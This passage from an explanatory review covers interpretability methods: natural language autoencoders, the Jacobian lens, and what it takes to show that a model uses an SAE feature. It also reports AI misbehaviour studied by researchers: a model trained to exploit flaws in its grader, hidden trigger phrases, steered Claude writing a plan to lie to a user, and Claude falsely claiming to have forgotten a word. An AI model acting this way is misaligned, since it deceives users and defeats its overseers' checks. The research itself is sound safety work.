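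The researchers also tested whether editing the text could change what the model does. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA text for the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in that text. They then rebuilt one activation from the original text and another from the edited text, and added the difference to the model's activation at the line break. When they added the difference at high enough strength, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the model's activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on the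 rhyme.

In a second test, the model had to give an odd number although its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA text made odd answers more common, even though the edit didn't mention them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see this as evidence that the text captured a belief behind the choice. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) suggest that adding the difference between the two rebuilt activations may work much like adding a line to the prompt that says even numbers are penalised. In that case, the result would show that the edit works as an instruction, but not that the original text described the model's state correctly.

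Many statements in the texts are false. The NLA text for a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage didn't mention. The theme tends to be right, but the details are often made up. For Claude Opus 4.6, about 64% of statements about the theme were plausible, compared with 28% of those about named people or things and 24% of those about finer details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred in the texts for neighbouring tokens, and they recommend reading the texts for their themes.

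The problem is worse in the open models. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked the four NLAs that Anthropic released for such models in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. The source passage contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the NLAs' statements. This measure is a little harsh, since a correct statement about what the model plans to write next would also count as unsupported. But many of the errors are clear. For example, one passage gave a person's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and an NLA text for it contained the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

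The same texts are informative enough that a judge who saw only the text could pick the passage's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Lek and colleagues also trained their own NLAs on three open models and tracked them during training. They compared each text with one written for a very similar passage (for example, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book"). Early on, the right text made the judge roughly two to three times as confident in the correct answer as the other text did. Within a few hundred training steps, this ratio had grown to between 3 and 11. Unsupported statements and badly written sentences also became more common over training.

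These trends are compatible if a false statement can carry true information. "Gellell" and "Ellzell" are wrong, but both resemble "Grizzell", and a reconstructor could learn to use that similarity. Anthropic's researchers found that the rate of false statements stayed roughly flat in the Claude models, so the increase may depend on the model or the details of training.

### Accurate reconstruction from false text

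Researchers in MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, tested how far truth and reconstruction can diverge by changing the summaries that Claude wrote for the warm start. They trained several NLAs on Qwen 2.5 7B with Anthropic's code and about a fifth of the usual documents.

In one version, every summary ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer learned to add this sentence to everything, but the second stage of training removed it within the first 100 of about 780 steps. In another version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the summaries themselves. After 200 steps, only 0.6% of the NLA texts still mentioned Carthage. Training therefore removes material that doesn't help reconstruction, probably because it takes up space in a text of limited length.

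In a third version, Claude had to write summaries in which every statement was false. The results were very different:

| Warm start | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | Plausible statements after warm start | Plausible statements at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False summaries | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from false summaries rebuilt activations almost as well as the ordinary one, even though its texts were almost entirely untrue. Training also made the ordinary NLA less truthful. But Claude usually quoted the passage's last word correctly in the false summaries, even when it made up the rest, and the finished texts were still vaguely on topic. An NLA whose warm start used only each summary's final paragraph, which described the last word, reached an FVE of 0.67, so a few correct fragments may account for most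 of the score. The study used one fairly small model, and its NLAs were much less truthful than Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, which had a lower FVE of 0.61.

Šekrst and Geld distinguish identifying an activation from describing it. A number plate identifies a car without describing it, and the reconstructor likewise needs only an identifier for the activation.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested which statements the released Qwen NLA's reconstructor depends on by replacing one specific statement at a time with a false alternative. The reconstruction got worse for only about 2% of 1,517 statements. The true share is probably higher, because a control test detected a topic known to be in the activation just 28% of the time. If the main test missed specific statements at the same rate, the share would be about 7%. Paraphrasing a text barely affected the reconstruction,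 but hiding its content words ruined it, so the reconstruction seems to depend mostly on the general topic.

Part of the reason is that the activation may not contain the details. Simple classifiers recovered specific facts from it only about a third as well as they recovered the topic. A verbalizer that has learned to write specific-sounding sentences will still include details when the activation lacks them.

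Dingeto also trained small NLAs on stories and market reports made from templates, so that the correct content of every activation was known. In all five ordinary training runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, which are false wordings that the reconstructor relies on. Dingeto tested for these codes with a second reconstructor that had never seen the verbalizer's texts. The share of coded wordings that mattered to the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true statements still mattered. A human reader wouldn't know the code either, and would take the false wordings at face value.

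Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in their NLAs and found little sign of them. Shuffling the paragraphs, rewording them or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly. These tests rule out codes that depend on word order or exact phrasing. They can't rule out a code like Dingeto's, which uses false statements, because a careful paraphrase of a false statement preserves its meaning. In early experiments without a warm start, the text in some runs became garbled while the FVE went up.

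### What the missing variance could be

An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 leaves 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained. Several explanations for this remainder are more ordinary than a part of the activation that has no name.

The first is unfinished training. The FVE grew roughly with the logarithm of training steps, so more training would probably raise it. The verbalizer may also translate poorly. In Dingeto's artificial market reports, classifiers could read certain items from the activation 55% to 72% of the time, but the verbalizer stated them correctly only 15% to 26% of the time. These items were ordinary words from a template, so a lack of vocabulary doesn't explain the gap. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), which trains verbalizers differently to reduce invented content, a verbalizer built on a 4-billion-parameter model read the activations of larger models better than verbalizers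 matched to those models.

The score can also miss information in the text. Lek and colleagues show this with the four activations (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Suppose the text describes (1, 0) only as horizontal. This is true and rules out half the candidates, but the remaining two, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), average to (0, 0), which was already the best guess without the text. The FVE stays at zero, so training does not favor this text over an empty one. Lek and colleagues therefore built Flow-NLA, whose reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation and uses the text to help remove the noise. If the noisy copy is near (1, 0), the word "horizontal" helps by ruling out (0, 1). On three open models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information, with less growth in unsupported statements.

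Finally, some of the variance may be noise, or bookkeeping that has little effect on the output. FVE gives more weight to larger values, and Delisle and Tan showed in their work on SAEs how much a few large values can distort such a measure.

A high FVE is equally weak evidence that the content can be named. The reconstructor is a copy of the model's early layers, so if the text repeated the original passage, the reconstructor could process it and produce nearly the same activation. FVE would then be high even if the activation contained many concepts that nobody could describe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw verbalizers quote whole sentences from the input, though the length limit prevents them from copying a long input.

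The verbalizer's prior knowledge creates a similar difficulty. Anthropic's researchers used an NLA on a model trained to exploit known flaws in the system that graded its answers. The NLA texts sometimes described those flaws as a documented phenomenon. An SAE had features for single habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea behind them. This suggests that free text can express something a dictionary misses. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the same model, which had been trained on documents about the flaws, so some of the explanation could have come from that training rather than from the activations.

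To show that part of an activation has no name, researchers would need to find a part that affects the model's output but that every translator loses, however it was trained. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention one possible case, a model with a hidden trigger phrase that sets off some trained behaviour. The model may be unable to put the trigger into words even when other methods can detect it. They call the concern speculative and found no sign that it had limited their audits.

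### The words a model is poised to use

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, starts from the model's vocabulary instead of asking for a description. Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each token, the method finds the direction that makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later in the text.

If an activation moves slightly, the final activations that follow from it move too. A table of slopes, called a Jacobian, gives the size of each change. The researchers average these tables over a thousand prompts, over all positions $t$ in a text, and over all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards:

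$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The model uses its unembedding matrix to turn a final activation into token scores. Multiplying $J_\ell$ by this matrix gives one direction for each token. The tokens whose directions the activation points along most strongly form a short list of words.

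Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" ranked high in the middle layers, although it appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the answer changed to "6". Such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 across 50 questions with a hidden middle step.

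The averaging is meant to pick out words that the model is generally disposed to produce, but it can miss effects that vary with context. If a direction makes "bank" more likely in texts about money and less likely, by the same amount, in texts about rivers, the effects cancel and the lens doesn't show the direction, even though the model uses it in both kinds of text.

The J-space is the set of activations that can be made by adding together a small number of these token directions, usually 25 or fewer, with no negative weights. The limit is essential because a vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has dimensions, so without it the directions could produce almost any activation. In the layers where the method works, about 25 directions are typically active at once. Together they never explained more than 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what the same number of random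 directions would explain.

To find out what this small part does, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every token over a range of layers, sparing those for words the model was about to write. The model still wrote fluently and predicted most ordinary text as before. It also did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and grammar, and finding an answer in a passage. But its scores on translation, summaries, analogies, sonnets and questions with a hidden middle step fell below those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Its arithmetic scores fell much less when it could write out its working.

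A concept can have an ordinary name even when more than nine tenths of its direction lies outside the J-space. The researchers also built a direction for each of many familiar concepts by recording the activation after the request "Tell me about" the concept and subtracting the average for other concepts. Only 6% to 7% of the typical concept's direction lay in the J-space. This result counts against the conclusion that at least 90% of what the model represents cannot be put into words.

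The small J-space part affects what the model reports more than the much larger remainder does. When the model had to think of an item in a category and name it, swapping in the J-space part of another item's direction put that other item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping in the remainder did so in 5%.

Content outside the J-space can also enter it when the model is asked about that content. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its own lines in about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers. When asked how long the lines were, it answered "46" for one passage, and numbers appeared in the lens at twenty positions. The model had evidently been tracking the width all along. Most SAE features also lie outside the J-space, and these are mainly about syntax and bookkeeping, which people have words for.

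The removal experiment is also limited because it removed only ten directions, when about 25 are usually active, and left most of each concept's direction in place. The abilities that survived may have depended on some of what remained.

### How well the lens works

Anthropic asked Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, to review the work. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda reports reproducing the core findings on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B and is convinced that models keep intermediate results in some shared space. Nanda considers the J-space only an approximation of that space, and expects the lens to miss some concepts and report others that aren't there. For example, many models write numbers one digit at a time, so they have no single token for twenty-two, but they could easily have a direction for it.

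The method may also be less useful on older models. In an informal attempt on GPT-2, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens in all eleven layers tested. The logit lens is a simpler method that applies the model's final scoring table directly to earlier activations. The attempt used at most 150 texts, but Nanda found that ten short prompts were enough to get good results on a larger model.

In later tests on open models, *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) found that the lens is better than other linear methods at finding features that change slowly over a text and are closely tied to the output. It is more likely to miss features that matter for only a single token. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) reports that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the strength in the Jacobians, and proposes leaving the rest out of the average as noise.

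Because the lens shows only single tokens, it can make an ordinary concept look strange. If a model has to infer "black hole" on the way to "event horizon", the lens can show only "black", which a reader might take for a colour. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) extends the lens to phrases. Its method, Concept Lens, takes high-ranking tokens as possible first words and has the model complete them using the prompt as context, which gives candidates such as "black hole". It then places each candidate in a fixed text with an instruction to remember it, followed by the sentence "The capital of France is Paris." The activations on that unrelated sentence give a direction for the phrase. Finally, it ranks phrases and single tokens together by how well they match the original activation.

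On 2,400 prompts with a hidden phrase, tested on five open models, the phrase reached the top ten 36.6% of the time with the J-lens and 54.5% with a related lens called the R-lens. An earlier method, which needs a list of concepts in advance, reached 21.7%. When Gong and colleagues added the correct phrase to the candidates, it reached the top ten in 80% to 99% of cases, depending on the model and the lens. Many of the failures therefore occurred because the right phrase was not among the candidates. This is encouraging for concepts with familiar names, but for a concept without one, the search would still return the closest existing phrase, and the ranking would not show that the match was incomplete.

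### Labels written from directions

The same approach can produce labels for SAE features. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) add a feature's decoder direction to the activations of a Gemma 3 model while it processes a fixed prompt, and train the model's later layers to write a label. The labeller receives none of the passages that activate the feature. Meng and colleagues argue that older labels describe only what those passages have in common, while theirs draw on how the model represents the feature.

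The trained model still depends indirectly on top passages, because its training labels came from Neuronpedia, where a language model had written them after reading those passages. If many features for particular kinds of apostrophe are labelled "apostrophes", the trained model will learn to give similar directions the same label. It may avoid having to collect passages for each new feature, but it can repeat mistakes that came from reading the original passages.

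Meng and colleagues measured how often the new labels matched Neuronpedia's on features that weren't in the training data. The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, did best on directions from an early layer. Its labels matched for 52% to 56% of features sampled from the whole dictionary and for about 80% of the low-numbered ones, which tend to be more general in this type of dictionary. The smallest model, reading a late layer, produced matching labels for only 4% to 7% of features from the whole dictionary. Meng and colleagues point out that a label can match Neuronpedia's and still be incorrect. When the two labels differ, the older one could be wrong.

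The training and test sets also included only features whose passages shared a clear pattern, so the results don't cover the features that most need explaining. A model trained to write short, confident labels will probably write one even for a direction with no clear meaning.

The two kinds of label could still be useful together, because labels from passages depend on the SAE's encoder and labels from directions depend on its decoder. A good test would be to use the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained with frozen random decoder directions, whose features still got sensible labels from passages. If a verbalizer gave one of these random directions a fluent label, that label would have to come from the verbalizer, not the feature.

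## What it takes to show that a model uses a named concept

The passages used to label a feature show when it is active, but saying that a model "uses its plural-noun feature to choose the verb" is a claim about what the feature changes. Different parts of an SAE determine these two things. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, describe a feature as reading from the model's activation through its encoder weights and writing to it through its decoder direction. Either the encoder weights or the decoder direction can have a clear meaning when the other does not, so good evidence for a feature's label can be almost no evidence for a claim about its effect.

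### What activates a feature and what it changes

An input-side description covers the text that activates a feature, and an output-side description covers the feature's effect on what the model writes. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. Strengthening it makes the model write about war. Together, the two descriptions suggest that the feature promotes the word "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither conveys alone.

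Two methods produced the output-side descriptions. The first multiplies the feature's direction by the model's unembedding matrix to score every token, then uses a language model to summarise the highest and lowest scorers. The second forces the feature to a high value on 32 random snippets of text and summarises the tokens whose scores change most. Both take much less computation than searching a large body of text for passages that activate the feature.

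The researchers then tested each description in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to the description and five that should not. The description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average than the other five. For the output test, the researchers strengthened the feature while the model continued prompts such as "I think", then did the same with two random features. A judge had to pick the set of texts that matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. Input-side descriptions usually did better on the input test and output-side descriptions on the output test, often by wide margins. Descriptions based on both kinds of evidence generally did best.

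To find out how often the two sides disagree, Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared descriptions of 100 Gemma Scope features by hand:

| Relation between the two descriptions | Share |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Different aspects that combine into a fuller description | 23% |
| Output side names a broader concept | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

For one feature in the last group, the input side was "notable locations, organizations, or events" and the output side was self-reflection and purpose. The comparison included only descriptions that had passed both tests, but the input test is easy to pass. If a feature is active only on plural nouns in algebra, the label "plural nouns" passes as long as one of the five sentences happens to mention algebra. The percentages are therefore a rough guide.

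A feature may also lack an input-side description because the text searched contained nothing that activates it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features that Neuronpedia listed as never active and wrote prompts based on their output sides. These prompts activated 62% of the features from one type of site in the model and 9% from another. For most of the features that activated, a single token at the start of a text was enough.

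Many features have no coherent output. Liu and Deng scored every token for each feature using only the weights. They counted a feature's output as coherent if its top ten tokens were similar in spelling and meaning and its scores were concentrated on few tokens. About 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B qualified. Those figures depend on the cutoffs, which Liu and Deng set at the median of one layer, so the change with depth is more informative. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no features in the first layers had a coherent output, compared with over half in the last. Features whose encoder weights matched a coherent group of input tokens were common in early layers and nearly disappeared after the first third of the model. An early feature may therefore have a very good label for its inputs but affect the output only through later layers.

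An output-side description also assumes that a feature has much the same effect each time. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested this in one layer of Gemma 2 2B by removing each feature in up to 64 contexts and recording how the scores of all tokens changed. Among features linked to recalling a city's country, the changes had one consistent direction for only 5 of 7,715 features in a ReLU SAE, 14 of 1,167 in a Top-k SAE and 6 of 1,750 in a Matryoshka SAE. The changes stayed within a few directions for a larger share of features, 14% to 36%.

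Features selected for copying, rule-following and similar tasks were no more consistent, with 3 of 239 having a single direction. That makes sense, because a feature that helps the model copy a word has to promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in the next. "Copies an earlier word" could describe such a feature well even though no list of promoted tokens would. Hoang and colleagues' cutoffs left many features unclassified, so the results don't show that all the others have erratic effects.

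### Labels that fail under intervention

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues audited 300 of the labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, choosing them at random from the top-scoring 0.6%. Even these labels predicted activity only moderately well. The neurons were active on 64% of the tested words and phrases that their labels covered, and the labels covered 50% of those on which the neurons were active. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" was inactive on "Thursday" in one sentence.

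The researchers then tested whether the neurons carried the concepts in their labels. Suppose a model completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". They would also run it on "The year after 2000 is" and copy a neuron's value from that run into the first. If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to "2001". They applied this swap to tasks involving numbers, verb tense and capital cities, using larger and larger groups of neurons. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels changed the answer about as often as neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen by labels about numbers did somewhat better.

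The layers did contain neurons that mattered, but the labels had failed to identify them. When the researchers ranked neurons by how closely their activity followed the concept in the test sentences, the top 20% in the first layer accounted for 80% of the effect. But this result is about neurons, which are often polysemantic, and no neuron changed an answer by itself in any of the tasks. We can't infer from it how often labels of SAE features would fail the same test.

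### Removing a feature and nothing else

To test a feature's effect, researchers usually either ablate it, which means setting it to zero, or steer with it, which means setting it to a chosen value. Ablation tests whether a behaviour depends on the feature, and steering tests whether the feature can produce that behaviour. Both require putting the edited feature back into the model. If researchers do this by replacing the activation with the SAE's edited reconstruction, they also remove everything the SAE missed, because no SAE reconstructs activations perfectly.

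Suppose an activation is (3, 1), and the model's preference for "are" over "is" equals the second number. The only active feature is labelled "plural nouns", with direction (1, 0) and strength 2.5. The reconstruction is (2.5, 0), which leaves an error of (0.5, 1). Replacing the activation with this reconstruction lowers the preference for "are" from 1 to 0. Setting the feature to zero changes the reconstruction to (0, 0), but the preference stays at 0. If we compared only the original activation with the edited reconstruction, we could wrongly conclude that the preference depends on the feature.

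Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, describe an edit that avoids this problem:

$$h' = h + D(z' - z)$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $D$ is the table of decoder directions, and $z$ and $z'$ are the feature strengths before and after the edit. The formula changes the activation only by the amount that the edit changes the reconstruction, so if $z' = z$, the activation stays the same. In the example, $h'$ = (3, 1) − (2.5, 0) = (0.5, 1), and the preference for "are" stays at 1. When Hoang and colleagues measured the consistency of effects, they instead compared two reconstructions, one with the feature and one without, so the error was missing from both.

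Even when the error is preserved, an SAE that underestimates a feature will also understate its importance, because ablation leaves part of the feature in the activation (0.5 of its direction in the example). A large steering value can also push the activation to a point it would never reach on ordinary text, where the model's response may be unrepresentative. Lamsiyah and colleagues suggest comparing the results with those from random directions of the same size and from values that the feature takes naturally. Other dictionaries are also worth testing, since SAEs whose directions had to stay close to random starting points did as well as ordinary ones on an editing test.

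### A change that takes an unused route

Even a carefully controlled edit can change a model's answer through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) illustrate this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a tiny network that turns an input $x$ into three numbers, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third. The first number doesn't affect the output. Changing the second would affect it, but the second is normally always zero, so the output equals the third number, which is the input.

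For inputs 1 and 5, the network's activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching along a direction means changing the first activation so that it extends as far along that direction as the second does. The direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) combines the ignored number with the one that is always zero. The two activations extend 0.71 and 3.54 along it, so the patch adds 2.83 × (0.71, 0.71, 0), or (2, 2, 0), to the first. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

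The patch changed the output from 1 to 5, just as replacing the stored input would. But the third number, which normally carries the input, is still 1. The patch used the difference between the inputs in a number that has no effect on the output to change another number that is normally the same for every input. Patching either of these two numbers alone leaves the output at 1. A feature along this direction could have an accurate label, because its strength would rise with the input, and editing it would control the output. It would still be wrong to conclude that the network normally computes its output this way.

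Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in the small version of GPT-2. The task uses sentences in which two people, such as Mary and John, go somewhere and John then hands something over. Asked to name the recipient, the model prefers "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. They trained a direction to reverse this preference in an MLP layer, a part of the model that processes each token separately. Earlier work had found that this layer contributed little to the task. These are the average reductions in the model's preference for the right name, where anything above 100% means that it came to prefer the wrong one:

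| What the researchers patched | Reduction in preference |
|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% |
| Trained direction in the MLP layer | 47% |
| Same direction without the part that later steps ignore | 13.5% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 141% |
| Same direction without the part that later steps ignore | 128% |

Without the ignored part, the direction in the MLP layer lost most of its effect, as expected if it worked like the misleading direction in the tiny network. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect. The problem can easily arise in MLP layers. This one compresses 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 of the original dimensions have no effect on the output.

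Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They note that the tiny network's output can also be written as $x - x + x$. On this view, the network holds two extra copies of the input that normally cancel out, and the patch changes one of them, which gives 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. The direction would then be a real part of the network's structure. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in the tiny network, but they think it implausible that a real model would have cancelling copies in every layer where their argument predicts such a direction.

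Wu and colleagues also argue that the test of removing the ignored part can reject a direction that everyone accepts. When they apply it to the third number in the tiny network, patching along what remains gives 1.8 instead of 5. But this result depends on leaving the remaining direction shorter than 1. Rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do, gives the full 5. The misleading direction also gives 5 when treated the same way, so the test can't distinguish the two in such a small network.

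In GPT-2, patching the MLP direction made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the effect is large, because changing one component removes half the model's preference for the right name even though several components contribute to the choice. Both groups expect directions of this kind to be common in MLP layers. A changed answer shows that a direction can control the output, but researchers need further tests to show that the model's ordinary computation depends on it.

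### When removing a feature changes nothing

The opposite mistake is to conclude that the model doesn't use a feature because ablating it has no effect. Suppose two features each signal a plural subject with strength 1, and a later layer uses whichever value is larger. Removing either feature leaves the signal at 1, so testing them separately would suggest that neither matters. Removing both reduces it to 0. Makelov and colleagues mention a related problem, in which backup components are inactive during a task but take over when researchers change something else. Redundancy seems likely for grammatical number, because 101 features in one collection were labeled "plural nouns".

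Researchers can look for redundancy by removing features in groups, but this disturbs the model more than removing one, so a comparison group is essential. Hoang and colleagues removed nine Top-k features that were active on nearly all prompts in a task where the model had to apply labels defined in the prompt, while preserving the reconstruction error. On questions the model had answered correctly, this cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other features with similar activity left accuracy at 93.6% on average. The group clearly contributes to the task, although each feature in it may be dispensable on its own.

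An ablation also has no effect if the feature was never active. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, found cases of this in a toy model that stored 22 properties in 8 dimensions, each along a known direction. Bal matched each property to the SAE feature with the closest direction, then removed that feature while only that property was present. In a well-trained SAE, all 22 matches had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. But two of the matched features, with similarities above 0.999, were never active when their property was present, so removing them had no effect.

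The model had stored some pairs of properties in opposite directions along one line. The SAE learned a single feature for each such line, and because feature strengths can't be negative, the feature was active for only one property of the pair. Bal's matching ignored the sign of the similarity, so it counted the feature as a match for both. Checking the sign would have caught these two cases. Pushing the feature in the negative direction still increased the second property in the output with few side effects, so a feature can be useful for steering a property even when it is useless for monitoring it.

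Bal also tested a deliberately poor SAE, in which 17 of the 22 matched features were never active. In the abstract, Bal describes this as up to 77% of the features that passed the 0.90 cutoff, but most of the 22 had not passed it. In a later run with different computing settings, 18 passed and 3 of those were inactive. Bal's check on GPT-2 had only seven matches, one of them inactive, so there is still no reliable estimate for real models.

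### One claim at several levels of evidence

Lamsiyah and colleagues separate four outcomes that are easy to confuse. Recoverability is whether an SAE finds the true features, which researchers can check directly only when they know those features, as in Bal's toy model. Semantic interpretability is whether a label yields predictions that distinguish it from other possible labels. Mechanistic faithfulness is whether an explanation identifies computations that the unmodified model performs. Behavioural utility is whether features help with a particular task.

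A feature can do well on one test and badly on another. For instance, the survey cites a benchmark for making a model answer in a chosen language, where directions computed directly from activations scored 84.5 and directions from an SAE scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the SAE's contribution. It also doesn't show whether the SAE's language features have accurate labels.

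The survey grades the evidence for four kinds of claim, with recoverability left out and prediction given its own row. In slightly simplified form:

| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A label describes the feature | It fits selected activating passages | It predicts activity on new texts, including inactive ones | It also holds up on near misses and separates the feature from similar ones |
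| The feature predicts an outcome | The two correlate in the training data | The prediction works on new data and is compared with a baseline | It works in other settings, and the baseline had the same information |
| The feature has a role in the model's computation | The feature is active at the time, or an edit without good controls changes behaviour | A targeted edit has the predicted effect | Tests also cover changes in meaning, reconstruction error, and other routes or links in the circuit |
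| The feature can control behaviour | A few selected examples work | It beats a baseline, with other abilities checked | It beats well-matched alternatives, with side effects, robustness and persistence checked |

The table doesn't specify how large an effect has to be. A 1% change in the model's preference between two verbs could count as moderate evidence that a feature has a role in the computation, so a claim should include the size of the effect.

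"The model uses its plural-noun feature to choose the verb" combines a description with a claim about the model's computation. It also assumes that there is only one such feature. Depending on the evidence, a more accurate sentence would be:

| Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Someone read the top passages | "The passages that most activate this feature contain plural nouns." |
| The label predicts activity on new texts, with random inactive texts for comparison | "Texts that activate this feature usually contain plural nouns." |
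| A revised label passes on near misses and similar features | "This feature is active on plural nouns in algebra, unlike the similar features we tested." |
| The feature's activity predicts the verb in new sentences | "This feature helps us predict whether the model will write 'is' or 'are'." |
| Steering changes the verb more than matched alternatives do | "Strengthening this feature makes the model write 'are' more often." |
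| Ablation changes the verb, with the error preserved and matched controls | "In these sentences, removing this feature makes 'are' less likely after a plural subject." |
| Changing the subject's number changes the feature, later components respond to it, and tests of other routes support the same explanation | "In these sentences, the model uses this feature as one source of information about the subject's number when it chooses the verb." |

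Only the last sentence includes the word "uses", and it leaves out "its plural-noun feature" because other features may do the same job. For real models, the best available evidence on this question comes from the circuits that Marks and colleagues found for verb agreement. Lamsiyah and colleagues accept these circuits as evidence that the features play a role in the computation for the sentences tested, and call for tests in other tasks and contexts. The circuits contained dozens of features, so it is fair to say that, in sentences like "The athlete that the managers like…", a group of features related to grammatical number helps to determine the verb.

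## Features named after mental states

AI researchers have long named parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped the programs would have. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott described a programmer who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" before showing that it understands anything. Such a name may mislead the programmer most of all. McDermott recommended calling the loop "G0034" and then trying to convince someone that it carries out part of understanding. He called such hopeful names "wishful mnemonics", and *Wishful Mnemonics* (2023) recounts that the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell later used the term in a list of fallacies about AI.

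A learned feature starts out as a number, and people label it afterwards. "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" (McDermott, 1976) criticized programmers for naming a procedure "UNDERSTAND" without evidence that it understood anything, and suggested a neutral name such as "G0034". A feature label such as "deception" does have some evidence behind it, but the evidence is usually about text. If a feature is active on stories about liars, "deception" is a fair description of the stories, but "the deception feature is active" can be misread as a claim that the model is being deceptive. The label "plural nouns" is unlikely to be misread this way, because it doesn't name a state the model could be in.

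The mistake matters for safety because a developer might cite an inactive "deception" feature as evidence that a model is honest. The inactivity is good evidence only if the feature activates when the model itself deceives someone.

### Deception and flattery in Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found features in Claude 3 Sonnet that they named "treacherous turns", "biding time / hiding strength", "secrecy or discreetness" and "sycophantic praise". The passages that most strongly activated "treacherous turns" included complaints about companies that add advertising once they dominate a market, and those for "biding time" included dialogue about waiting years for revenge. The SAEs' training text contained no conversations in the format people use with Claude, so these passages showed deception and flattery by people, not by Claude.

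Steering gave the names more support. When the researchers set the secrecy feature to five times its highest observed value, Claude wrote out a plan to lie to the user. With the praise feature set the same way, it heaped praise on someone who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses". But steering shows only that a feature can produce a behaviour, as a feature for pirate speech presumably would, and not that Claude has the mental state the feature is named after.

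In one experiment, researchers asked Claude to forget a word, and it claimed that it had, although it can't do this. Just before the answer, a feature labelled "internal conflicts and dilemmas" was active. The passages that activated this feature most strongly included people saying they were torn. Forcing the feature to twice its maximum activation made Claude reveal the word and explain that it couldn't forget. Forcing a feature for openness and honesty had the same effect.

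The request describes an awkward situation, which may be enough to activate the feature, and a writer who has just described a dilemma often goes on to explain it. The feature's activity therefore does not establish that Claude was torn between obedience and honesty. To test this, researchers could use requests that are equally awkward but that Claude can carry out truthfully. If the feature is just as active on those requests, its activity is not a sign of a conflict about lying.

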